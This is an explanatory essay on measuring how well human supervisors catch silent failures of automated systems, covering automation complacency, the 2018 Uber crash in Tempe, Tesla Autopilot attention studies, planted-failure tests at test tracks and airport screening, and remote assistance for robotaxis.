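A takeover shows what a safety driver did at one moment, but most of a shift passes without one, and a silent failure can begin at any time. To estimate how many failures the driver would catch, an analyst also has to measure attention during the uneventful hours.

### Complacency and its neighbours

Automation complacency is poorer monitoring of a system that has usually worked well. It is easy to confuse with other causes of inattention. Fatigue comes from too little sleep or too much work, and it would also make the same person worse at driving an ordinary car. The vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch, and it happens even without automation. Over-trust is a belief that a system is more capable than it is. It can lead to complacency, but a driver who knows the car makes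 mistakes may still stop watching because it hasn't made one all week.

An employer can partly separate these causes by looking at when attention drops. If a driver's attention drops towards the end of every long shift, including shifts of manual driving, fatigue is a likely cause. A drop within each drive that disappears after a short break suggests a vigilance decrement. If attention declines over weeks without a failure and recovers after the car does something frightening, complacency is more likely. To measure over-trust, the employer has to ask drivers what they think the car can do.

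The classic experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Forty people did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunctions it missed. In some conditions, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, over four 30-minute sessions. In others, its reliability alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated.

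The constant conditions included a routine that was consistently poor, so complacency may depend on how steadily a system performs as well as how well it performs. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. This is somewhat encouraging for safety drivers, whose main job is to watch. But the sessions lasted half an hour, and laboratory malfunctions must be frequent enough to count. A test car may go thousands of miles between failures, and a bored driver can easily find a second task, such as using a phone.

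In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Like the 1993 experiment, the review linked complacency to situations where other tasks compete for a person's attention. A company therefore can't assume its most experienced drivers are its most watchful.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are poorly suited to monitoring. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for no more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't monitor equipment well after it has worked acceptably for a long time.

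Part of her argument applies even to an operator who never gets bored. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check it. The person can't verify every decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until nobody can correct it. Meanwhile, the operator's skills deteriorate from lack of use.

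The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving, since a city street is much busier than a dial that hardly moves. Bainbridge's remark about logs is more useful here. Managers had operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Any measure of attention based on a routine action, such as periodically touching the steering wheel, has the same weakness.

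### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had recorded its software's output, and a camera had recorded the safety driver, so investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could compare the two. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

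| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | None | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Looking down |
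| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Looking down |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hears an alert |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Starts to steer |

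The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to warn the driver during that second. When the second was up, preventing the crash would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, leaving the driver to handle the emergency.

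The failure was silent to the driver until the last fifth of a second before impact. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving a bend would have stopped it in time. That limit looks slightly cautious, because full braking would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. A driver could probably have braked about 0.7 seconds later and still stopped. But by the time this driver looked up, even instant full braking could hardly have stopped the car in time.

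A log that timed the driver's reaction from the alert, as California's 2014 rule required, would have recorded 0.18 seconds, far below the average for Google's trained drivers. She was almost certainly responding to what she saw when she looked up rather than to the alert, so a driver who had missed the failure might have had the best reaction time in the fleet.

The driver looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and records showed that her account was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction then.

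The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It ruled out fatigue, and a vigilance decrement is a poor explanation because the streaming started before the car reached public roads. Complacency is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But a single crash can't show whether those trips had made her less watchful or whether she would have used her phone anyway. Uber had caught 18 other drivers violating its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

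### What Uber could have known beforehand

Arizona did not require disengagement reports, but the car's data show what one would have contained for that evening. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the driver that it was leaving autonomous mode. She took control 3 seconds later, tagged the event on the tablet and switched autonomous mode back on after another 10 seconds. The entry would have shown that she responded to the alert and followed the procedure. About four minutes before the alert, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

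Inattention can improve a fleet's disengagement rate, since drivers looking at their phones take over less often. Crash records would probably not have revealed the inattention either, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, another vehicle had hit the test car.

The driver's personnel record was also reassuring. She had no reprimands, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could assess without checking where she looked while the car was driving.

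Uber's test cars had cameras facing the driver, so the company had the evidence it needed. But managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a possible violation, and NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's. Uber also recorded only the checks that found a violation. It knew that 18 drivers had broken the phone policy, but without the total number of checks it couldn't estimate how common phone use was. The same verification bias makes a catch rate hard to calculate.

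A small random sample would have avoided that bias. If a driver looks down 34% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten still images taken at widely spaced random moments will show her doing so. One such image proves little, because attentive drivers also glance at their instruments. But a hundred images would be enough to estimate the share of time she looks down to within about nine percentage points, and so to distinguish a driver who looks down a third of the time from one who looks down 10% of the time.

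Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried a second employee, who sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this job and removed the second employee, which allowed it to run more cars. NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a layer of protection. The second employee was the person best placed to notice an inattentive driver, could have spotted a hazard, and would probably have discouraged the driver from watching television.

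When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a mandatory break after two hours. It also installed cameras that triggered a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Breaks help with fatigue and the vigilance decrement, while a camera may discourage phone use whatever the reason.

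### Do Tesla drivers keep watching?

Owners of Level 2 cars have the same duty to watch the road as safety drivers, but they aren't trained or employed to do it. Two analyses seem to disagree about how well people watch the road while using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and in every case they judged that the driver had.

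Morando and colleagues (2021) studied where drivers looked, using glance data from around 290 driver-initiated disengagements, according to the car news site InsideEVs. With Autopilot on, 22% of the off-road glances they compared lasted more than two seconds, against 4% with it off, ScienceAlert reported. Drivers were also less likely to check their mirrors and side windows when Autopilot was on.

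Both analyses come from the same research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Wang and Zhou list as covering 122 participants and 511,000 miles, so differences between drivers are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. The findings are also compatible, because a driver can look away for three seconds on an empty motorway and still respond in time to every junction they see coming.

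Drivers do seem to have anticipated most of the tricky situations. Rei reported in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, that 90.6% of the responses were anticipatory, meaning that the driver acted before the problem arose. Another 4.5%, or about 390, were rapid responses. These are better evidence about silent failures, which drivers often cannot anticipate.

The way Fridman and colleagues selected situations is a bigger limitation. They started from disengagements, and the car initiated only 0.5% of the nearly 20,000 in the MIT study, according to a news story in Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*. So the driver had already acted in almost every case they reviewed. If a driver should have taken over but didn't, there would usually have been no disengagement for them to review.

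Zero late responses in 8,729 situations is still a striking result. By the Poisson limits for a count of zero, the true rate in similar situations is probably no higher than about one in 2,300. But this rate measures only how promptly people acted when they did take over. The share of all failures they caught could be much lower than the share of takeovers that were prompt.

The sample of drivers was unusual too. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* reported that some participants drove MIT's own cars, after screening and more training than an ordinary buyer gets. Others were owners who volunteered through flyers, social networks and online forums, including some popular with Tesla enthusiasts. The article's author disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, so he wasn't a neutral critic. But the researchers also acknowledged that safety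 problems might emerge over longer periods than they studied.

This selection weakens the reassuring result more than the worrying one, because volunteers who know a camera is recording them probably drive more carefully than usual. If they still look away for longer with Autopilot on, ordinary owners probably do too.

Morando and colleagues' comparison centres on takeovers, so some of the manual driving it covers comes just after the driver chose to take control. People may be unusually alert at such moments, which would make the difference between 22% and 4% larger than in a comparison of ordinary driving.

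### From glances to missed failures

A simple model can connect long glances away from the road to missed failures. Suppose failures begin at random moments without warning, and the driver catches one only if he or she looks at the road within two seconds of its start. One driver looks away ten times a minute for one second each time, and another looks away once a minute for five seconds.

The first driver's eyes are off the road 17% of the time, but every glance ends soon enough to catch a failure. The second driver's eyes are off the road only 8% of the time, but a failure that begins in the first three seconds of the long glance goes unseen for more than two seconds. Those three seconds make up 5% of every minute. The share of glances longer than two seconds is therefore more informative than the total time spent looking away.

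The same model gives a rough estimate of the danger in Tempe. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Even if the other six lasted only 3 seconds each, a failure starting at a random moment would have had about a 6% chance of going unseen for more than two seconds.

That figure is a minimum because it assumes that the driver understood everything as soon as she looked up. Wang and Zhou cite research on real near-crashes suggesting that drivers brake once they have built up enough visual evidence of an approaching collision, rather than after a fixed reaction time. A driver who has been looking at a phone only starts gathering that evidence when she looks up. Still, the model shows how a badly distracted driver could catch most failures for months, so a manager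 who sat in for an hour and saw one good takeover would have learned little about how attentive she usually was.

### What driver-monitoring systems measure

Carmakers have two main ways to check whether a driver is paying attention. Sensors in the steering wheel can detect the driver's hands or small movements of the wheel, and a camera can estimate where the driver is looking. The car prompts the driver if their hands have been off the wheel or their eyes off the road for too long.

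Neither wheel sensors nor cameras measure attention directly. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, so a wheel sensor may miss the kind of distraction that preceded the Tempe crash. A camera would be more likely to detect it. But a camera can't show whether a driver facing the road is thinking about driving, and some drivers have crashed while watching the road.

Monitoring also doesn't guarantee that drivers understand their role. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, asked around 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems about their habits and beliefs, and reported the results in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods and uses a camera to check their gaze. Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT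 Assist require hands on the wheel almost all the time, and Autopilot has also used a camera since 2021.

In a survey reported by The Autopian, a car news site, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. With about 200 users of each system, chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest figures. But people choose their cars, and the systems differ in many ways, so the survey doesn't show that hands-free driving or cameras cause over-trust. It also recorded what people felt comfortable doing, not how often they did it. A Super Cruise user who is comfortable looking away may still watch the road to avoid the camera system's alerts.

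Drivers also learn how a monitoring system works. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they spent a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The study examined what drivers did before, during and just after the car's attention reminders and its more severe response to an unresponsive driver, which is to slow the car and lock the driver out of Autopilot. The "windows of opportunity" are the periods when a driver can do something else without the safeguards intervening.

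An invented example shows why such windows matter for measurement. Suppose a system sounds a reminder when the driver has looked away for five seconds. In the first week, a driver looks away 20 times a day for six seconds each time, and gets 20 reminders a day. By the fourth week, the driver has learned to look up after four and a half seconds, but looks away 60 times a day. A manager who counts reminders would find none and conclude that the driver has become attentive. Under the two-second model, however, the dangerous time has risen from 80 seconds a day to 150.

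A company that wants to measure attention should record the length and timing of every glance, treat the number of reminders as a separate result, and follow the same drivers long enough to see them adapt. Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common any pattern is among owners, and a month may be too short to show how people behave after a year without a serious failure. Beginners are also still learning what the car can do, so changes in their first month may reflect growing skill as well as complacency.

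The 2026 recordings from Wang and Zhou show the road but not the driver. Adding a camera that faces the driver would let researchers compare takeovers that followed a long glance away from the road with those that followed steady watching.

Gaze data can give only an upper limit on the catch rate for silent failures. If long glances away from the road hide 6% of failures until it is too late, the driver can catch at most 94%. To catch the rest, a driver who is looking at the road must still notice each failure, understand it and act in time, and a camera can't measure how often that happens.

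## Testing supervisors with planted failures

A camera can show that a driver is facing the road, but to measure how many silent failures the driver catches, a tester has to know when the failures happen. The most direct way is to plant them, which means introducing them on purpose, so the tester knows when the supervisor should have acted. If the tester plants 20 failures and the supervisor catches 15 in time, the catch rate is 75%, and the tester can identify the five misses without searching through video.

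A tester who plants failures knows how many there were to catch, which disengagement logs don't show. The test is somewhat less realistic, though, because somebody chose the failures and arranged the conditions.

### Designing the test

The choice of planted failures can affect the result as much as the supervisor does. Suppose a driver catches 95% of conspicuous failures and 50% of subtle ones. In a test where 80% of the failures are conspicuous, the driver scores 86%. If only 40% of the failures on the road are conspicuous, the same driver catches 68%. Testers can use past incidents, near misses and simulator runs to choose realistic failures. They should report a separate catch rate for each type, so that readers can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix.

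Supervisors must also not know when a test will come. If a planted failure arrives in the last hour of every shift, drivers will learn to pay attention in the last hour. One solution is to give every ten-minute period the same small chance of containing a planted failure, regardless of what happened in the period before. Some shifts will then have two and many will have none, and a driver who has just caught one will have no reason to relax.

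The test should start with a realistic uneventful period, because automation complacency takes time to develop. University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Sudden obstacles* describes a test in which a cube drops from a trailer into a car's path. Participants hear a cover story about the experiment's purpose and repeatedly drive through a version in which nothing falls. The cover story stops working once the cube drops, so each participant can be surprised only once.

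The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second fails to register a parked lorry. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop the car in about 33 metres, so a driver who only brakes has to start at least 1.7 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the lorry. Without a written deadline, the tester may be tempted to give credit to a driver who brakes later than that and hits the lorry at low speed.

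Participants have to be safe even if they do nothing. This rules out most planted driving failures on public roads, where other road users haven't agreed to take part. On a test track, the tester can use a soft obstacle and have a second person in the car who can take control. Supervisors can agree to tests in advance without knowing when they will happen.

### A surprise after 30 minutes

In two test-track experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly. In 2021, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used video from the experiments to time each driver's reactions (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*).

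The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. A trained driver in the back seat was really in control. Participants had learned beforehand that the system had limits, that they might have to intervene in situations such as an object in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. They also received reminders if they looked away from the road for too long or too often.

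After half an hour, the car came over a crest and a stationary object appeared in its lane, about 11 seconds ahead. The object was either a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the test car was about 3 seconds from the object. The test car didn't brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The catch rate was therefore 72%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 82%.

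| Group | Drivers | Crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon car | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Garbage bag | 46 | 13 | 28% |
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 | 0% |

All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Even so, a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

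Drivers with high trust apparently noticed the object as early as drivers with low trust, but waited longer to see what the car would do. Both groups first showed surprise roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. The typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. A gaze camera would have rated many of the drivers who crashed as attentive.

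The link with trust is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because the researchers asked about trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a balloon car may be more inclined to say they trusted the system. The result for hands on the wheel is also uncertain. With groups this small, the requirement could have done anything from lowering the crash rate by about 17 percentage points to raising it by about 25. However, Pipkorn and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to when drivers steered.

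It's hard to say whether ordinary drivers would do better or worse. The participants knew they were in a study, there was no other traffic, and hitting a garbage bag is not very frightening. But they hit the balloon car just as often as the bag, and they had received instructions and reminders that many owners would not get. They had also supervised the car for only half an hour, while an owner may go months without a failure.

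### How many trials a catch rate needs

A supervisor who catches 30 planted failures out of 30 has a perfect score, but chance could easily hide a weakness. If the true catch rate is p, the probability of n catches in a row is pⁿ. The lower 95% bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials this gives 0.905, so the tester can claim only that the catch rate is at least about 90%. The bound is one-sided because the tester wants to know how low the catch rate could be.

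Rearranging the formula gives the number of trials needed to support a particular claim. For 99%, it is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, which means 299 trials without a miss. One miss makes the test considerably longer:

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.05, catches, misses + 1) gives the bound for any result. The tester should choose the number of trials in advance, since somebody who keeps adding trials until they get a good bound will sometimes get one by luck.

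Such a test is also hard to pass. A supervisor who catches 99% of failures has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss, and one who catches 99.9% has a 74% chance. Failing the test doesn't show that the catch rate is below 99%.

These calculations assume that every trial is independent and has the same chance of success. Thirty catches by one driver are weak evidence about the rest of a fleet, because the other drivers may be worse. If only each driver's first surprise is realistic, demonstrating a 99% success rate requires 299 different people. Victor and colleagues' 76 drivers could have supported a claim of about 96% at most, even if none had crashed.

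### Fictional weapons at airports

Airports can plant far more failures because their screeners look at X-ray images, and adding a fake weapon to an image endangers no one. A system called threat image projection inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it.

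In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The system planted an item in 2.9% of the images they screened.

They wanted to know how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability, in this sense, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to luck in which images they happened to get. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has:

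new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first indication. Doubling the number to 186 would raise reliability to 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. A safety driver who faced one planted failure a week would need nearly two years to reach 93, so a company shouldn't judge individual drivers on a handful of tests.

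By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images, up from 93. The average score had risen, leaving less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the planted items, and the data can't separate these explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time.

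Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners detected 79% of these items, a smaller share than in the planted images. Screeners who scored higher on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of detecting an item by almost half, which would take a screener's detection rate from 79% to roughly 85%.

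So the planted images measure something relevant, but a screener who scores 90% on them wouldn't necessarily find 90% of real weapons. The 79% from the covert tests isn't the true rate either, because it depends on how hard the airport made those tests. The odds of passing the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds of passing the simplest.

### Separating ability from willingness to intervene

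The airport's system recorded no usable false alarm rate, so its scores don't show whether a screener is good at spotting threats or just sends every second bag for a search. Testers can use signal detection theory to tell the difference if the test includes normal cases as well as failures.

Suppose a supervisor catches 45 of 50 planted failures and intervenes needlessly in 20 of 1,000 normal cases. The catch rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 2%. Then:

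- Sensitivity: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.02) = 1.28 + 2.05 ≈ 3.3
- Criterion: c = −½ × (1.28 − 2.05) ≈ 0.39

A company can repeat the test after a training course to check whether the supervisor has become better at recognising failures or only quicker to intervene.

Having only 50 failures limits how precisely d′ can be estimated. With 45 caught, the true catch rate could be as low as 80%, which would reduce d′ to about 2.9 even if the measured false alarm rate were exactly right.

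Some of the normal cases, in which the system works properly, should look suspicious. If every odd-looking situation is a planted failure, supervisors can score well by reacting to anything unusual. A driving test could include a plastic bag blowing across the lane, which the car handles properly, and count an intervention there as a false alarm. The tester has to define these cases before the test.

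### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Tests need plenty of failures, but supervisors behave differently when failures are common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. The proportion of targets that people missed quadrupled when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

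Later studies disagree about why this happens. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many of these misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. A driver with 3 seconds to react seldom gets that chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

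Trained staff also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer didn't become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while radiologists in the clinic had missed 30%, according to the trade-press summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

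The first reading was ordinary clinical work and the second was a research session, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between them. The 30% is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers, and the true figure could be from about 18% to 45%. Still, a hospital that tested its radiologists only in special sessions would probably have overestimated how many cancers they found in daily practice.

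The effect can be even larger for types of target that almost never appear. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied a baggage-screening game whose players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A safety driver may face a similar mix of several familiar faults and many others that each occur once a year across a fleet.

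Signal detection theory explains part of the effect as a sensible adjustment. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people generally have fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, which means they have become more reluctant to respond. The supervisor in the example faced 1,000 normal cases and 50 failures, or 20 to 1. If the ratio on the road is 1,000 to 1 and each kind of mistake does the same harm as before, the best policy is to require evidence 50 times as strong before intervening.

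That policy leaves the supervisor's ability to tell failures from normal cases unchanged (d′ = 3.3) but raises the criterion by ln(50) ÷ d′, from 0.39 to about 1.56. False alarms fall from 20 per 1,000 normal cases to fewer than one, and the catch rate falls from 90% to 54%. Real people probably don't adjust this precisely, but the calculation shows how a supervisor could honestly score 90% in a test and catch little more than half of the failures at work.

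### When testing makes people more alert

The main objection to planted failures is that frequent tests measure how people supervise when they expect a test. Laboratory evidence supports this objection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. In some blocks, they added 50 displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In a later version with two possible target letters, the proportion found rose from 68% to 76%.

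Whether the extra alertness caused by planted failures distorts the results depends on whether the company keeps planting them. If it plants failures for a month and then stops, its drivers' alertness may fade, and the measured catch rate will then be too high. If it keeps planting them at the same rate indefinitely, the extra alertness becomes part of normal working conditions, and the catch rate is a fair measure of performance under those conditions. Airports use planted weapons in this way, partly to keep screeners alert.

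Permanent testing can also increase false alarms, and for a safety driver, a false alarm could mean an unnecessary swerve in traffic. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies for missed rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their students made so few false alarms that a small rise would have been hard to detect.

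A company that wants to know how its drivers perform without frequent tests can do as Evans and colleagues did, planting failures rarely and spreading them across many drivers. It can also check whether the tests change behaviour by randomly assigning drivers to different rates, such as one planted failure a week or one every two months. If the second group catches a smaller share, the first group's result probably overstates how well drivers perform when they aren't being tested. Reliably detecting a difference between catch rates of 90% and 80% requires about 200 planted failures in each group, so the comparison takes time.

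### When planted failures don't look real

The other main objection is that supervisors may catch planted failures for reasons that wouldn't help with real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), with 83 professional screeners and 600 planted images from an airport. In about one image in six, the fictional item was oddly aligned with the things around it. A bomb might lie at an angle in a tray where everything else was straight.

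These misaligned items were easier to find, but excluding them would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to about 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the bags with simple contents, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the ordinary score probably overstates how often screeners would detect a real threat.

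The equivalent mistake in driving would be to plant a realistic fault on an empty track when the same fault on the road tends to happen among cyclists and delivery vans. A tester can reduce this problem by recreating recorded failures in a simulator along with the surrounding traffic. To check whether planted failures are recognizable, the tester can mix them with an equal number of real ones and ask experienced supervisors who haven't seen them before to guess which are which. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, something distinguishes the planted failures from the real ones.

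Testers should also retire failures that many supervisors have seen and keep some types in reserve. Becker and colleagues found that when all the extra displays contained one of the two target letters, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a related experiment suggested that the extra displays had led students to look towards shapes resembling the letter they had practised most.

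A fleet that always plants missed obstacles may train its drivers to spot missed obstacles, so a rising score is weak evidence that they would notice a car drifting into a cycle lane. Holding back one type of failure until the test gives a better idea of how drivers would handle an unfamiliar failure, although the test team can only plant failures it has thought of.

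## Measuring remote assistance

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to notice a failure, whether planted or real. Instead, companies employ remote assistants, who respond to requests for help from vehicles on the road. The vehicle usually initiates these requests, so even an assistant who handles every one correctly can't prevent a mistake that the vehicle hasn't detected.

### How a vehicle asks for help

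Motional, a robotaxi company, described a typical request for remote assistance in one of seven letters that companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. The vehicle meets something ambiguous, stops and sends its remote staff information about the scene and a proposed plan. An assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre only if its own sensors show that it is safe. The collection of letters opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

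Waymo's vehicles request help more readily. According to Waymo's letter, they may send a request even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone responds. Assistants' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A raw count would therefore mix trivial requests with ones made in dangerous situations, and would include many that the vehicles resolved without human help.

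Delays are a bigger problem for remote drivers than for assistants, who only give advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. At 35 miles per hour, a vehicle travels about 2.3 or 3.9 metres in that time. A remote driver would see the road after that delay, and the steering command would then take time to travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the seven companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

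An extra tenth of a second matters much less when a stationary vehicle is waiting for advice. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", and the assistant presumably spends most of that time looking at the scene and deciding how to respond. Typical delays are also a poor guide to the worst ones. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500.

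Tesla's remote staff normally give advice too, but they can drive a vehicle as a last resort, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Tesla says in its letter that they can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and that the vehicle then limits them to 10 miles per hour. Tesla did not disclose its delays, but if the total delay were half a second, a vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour would travel 2.2 metres before a command to brake took effect.

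Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped vehicle to move at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Analysts should count sessions like these separately from advice, because a mistake by the assistant can move the vehicle directly.

### Mistakes that never reach a person

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, so at an average of 15 miles per hour, roughly 1,600 vehicles would have been moving at once, or 23 per assistant. Nobody could watch that many closely, and Waymo has its assistants wait for requests instead.

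A vehicle does not request remote assistance when its software is confident in a wrong decision. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes this to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software sometimes wrongly concluded that the vehicle was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way.

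The share of a vehicle's mistakes that remote assistance prevents is therefore a product of three rates:

share prevented = share in which it asks × share answered in time × share answered correctly

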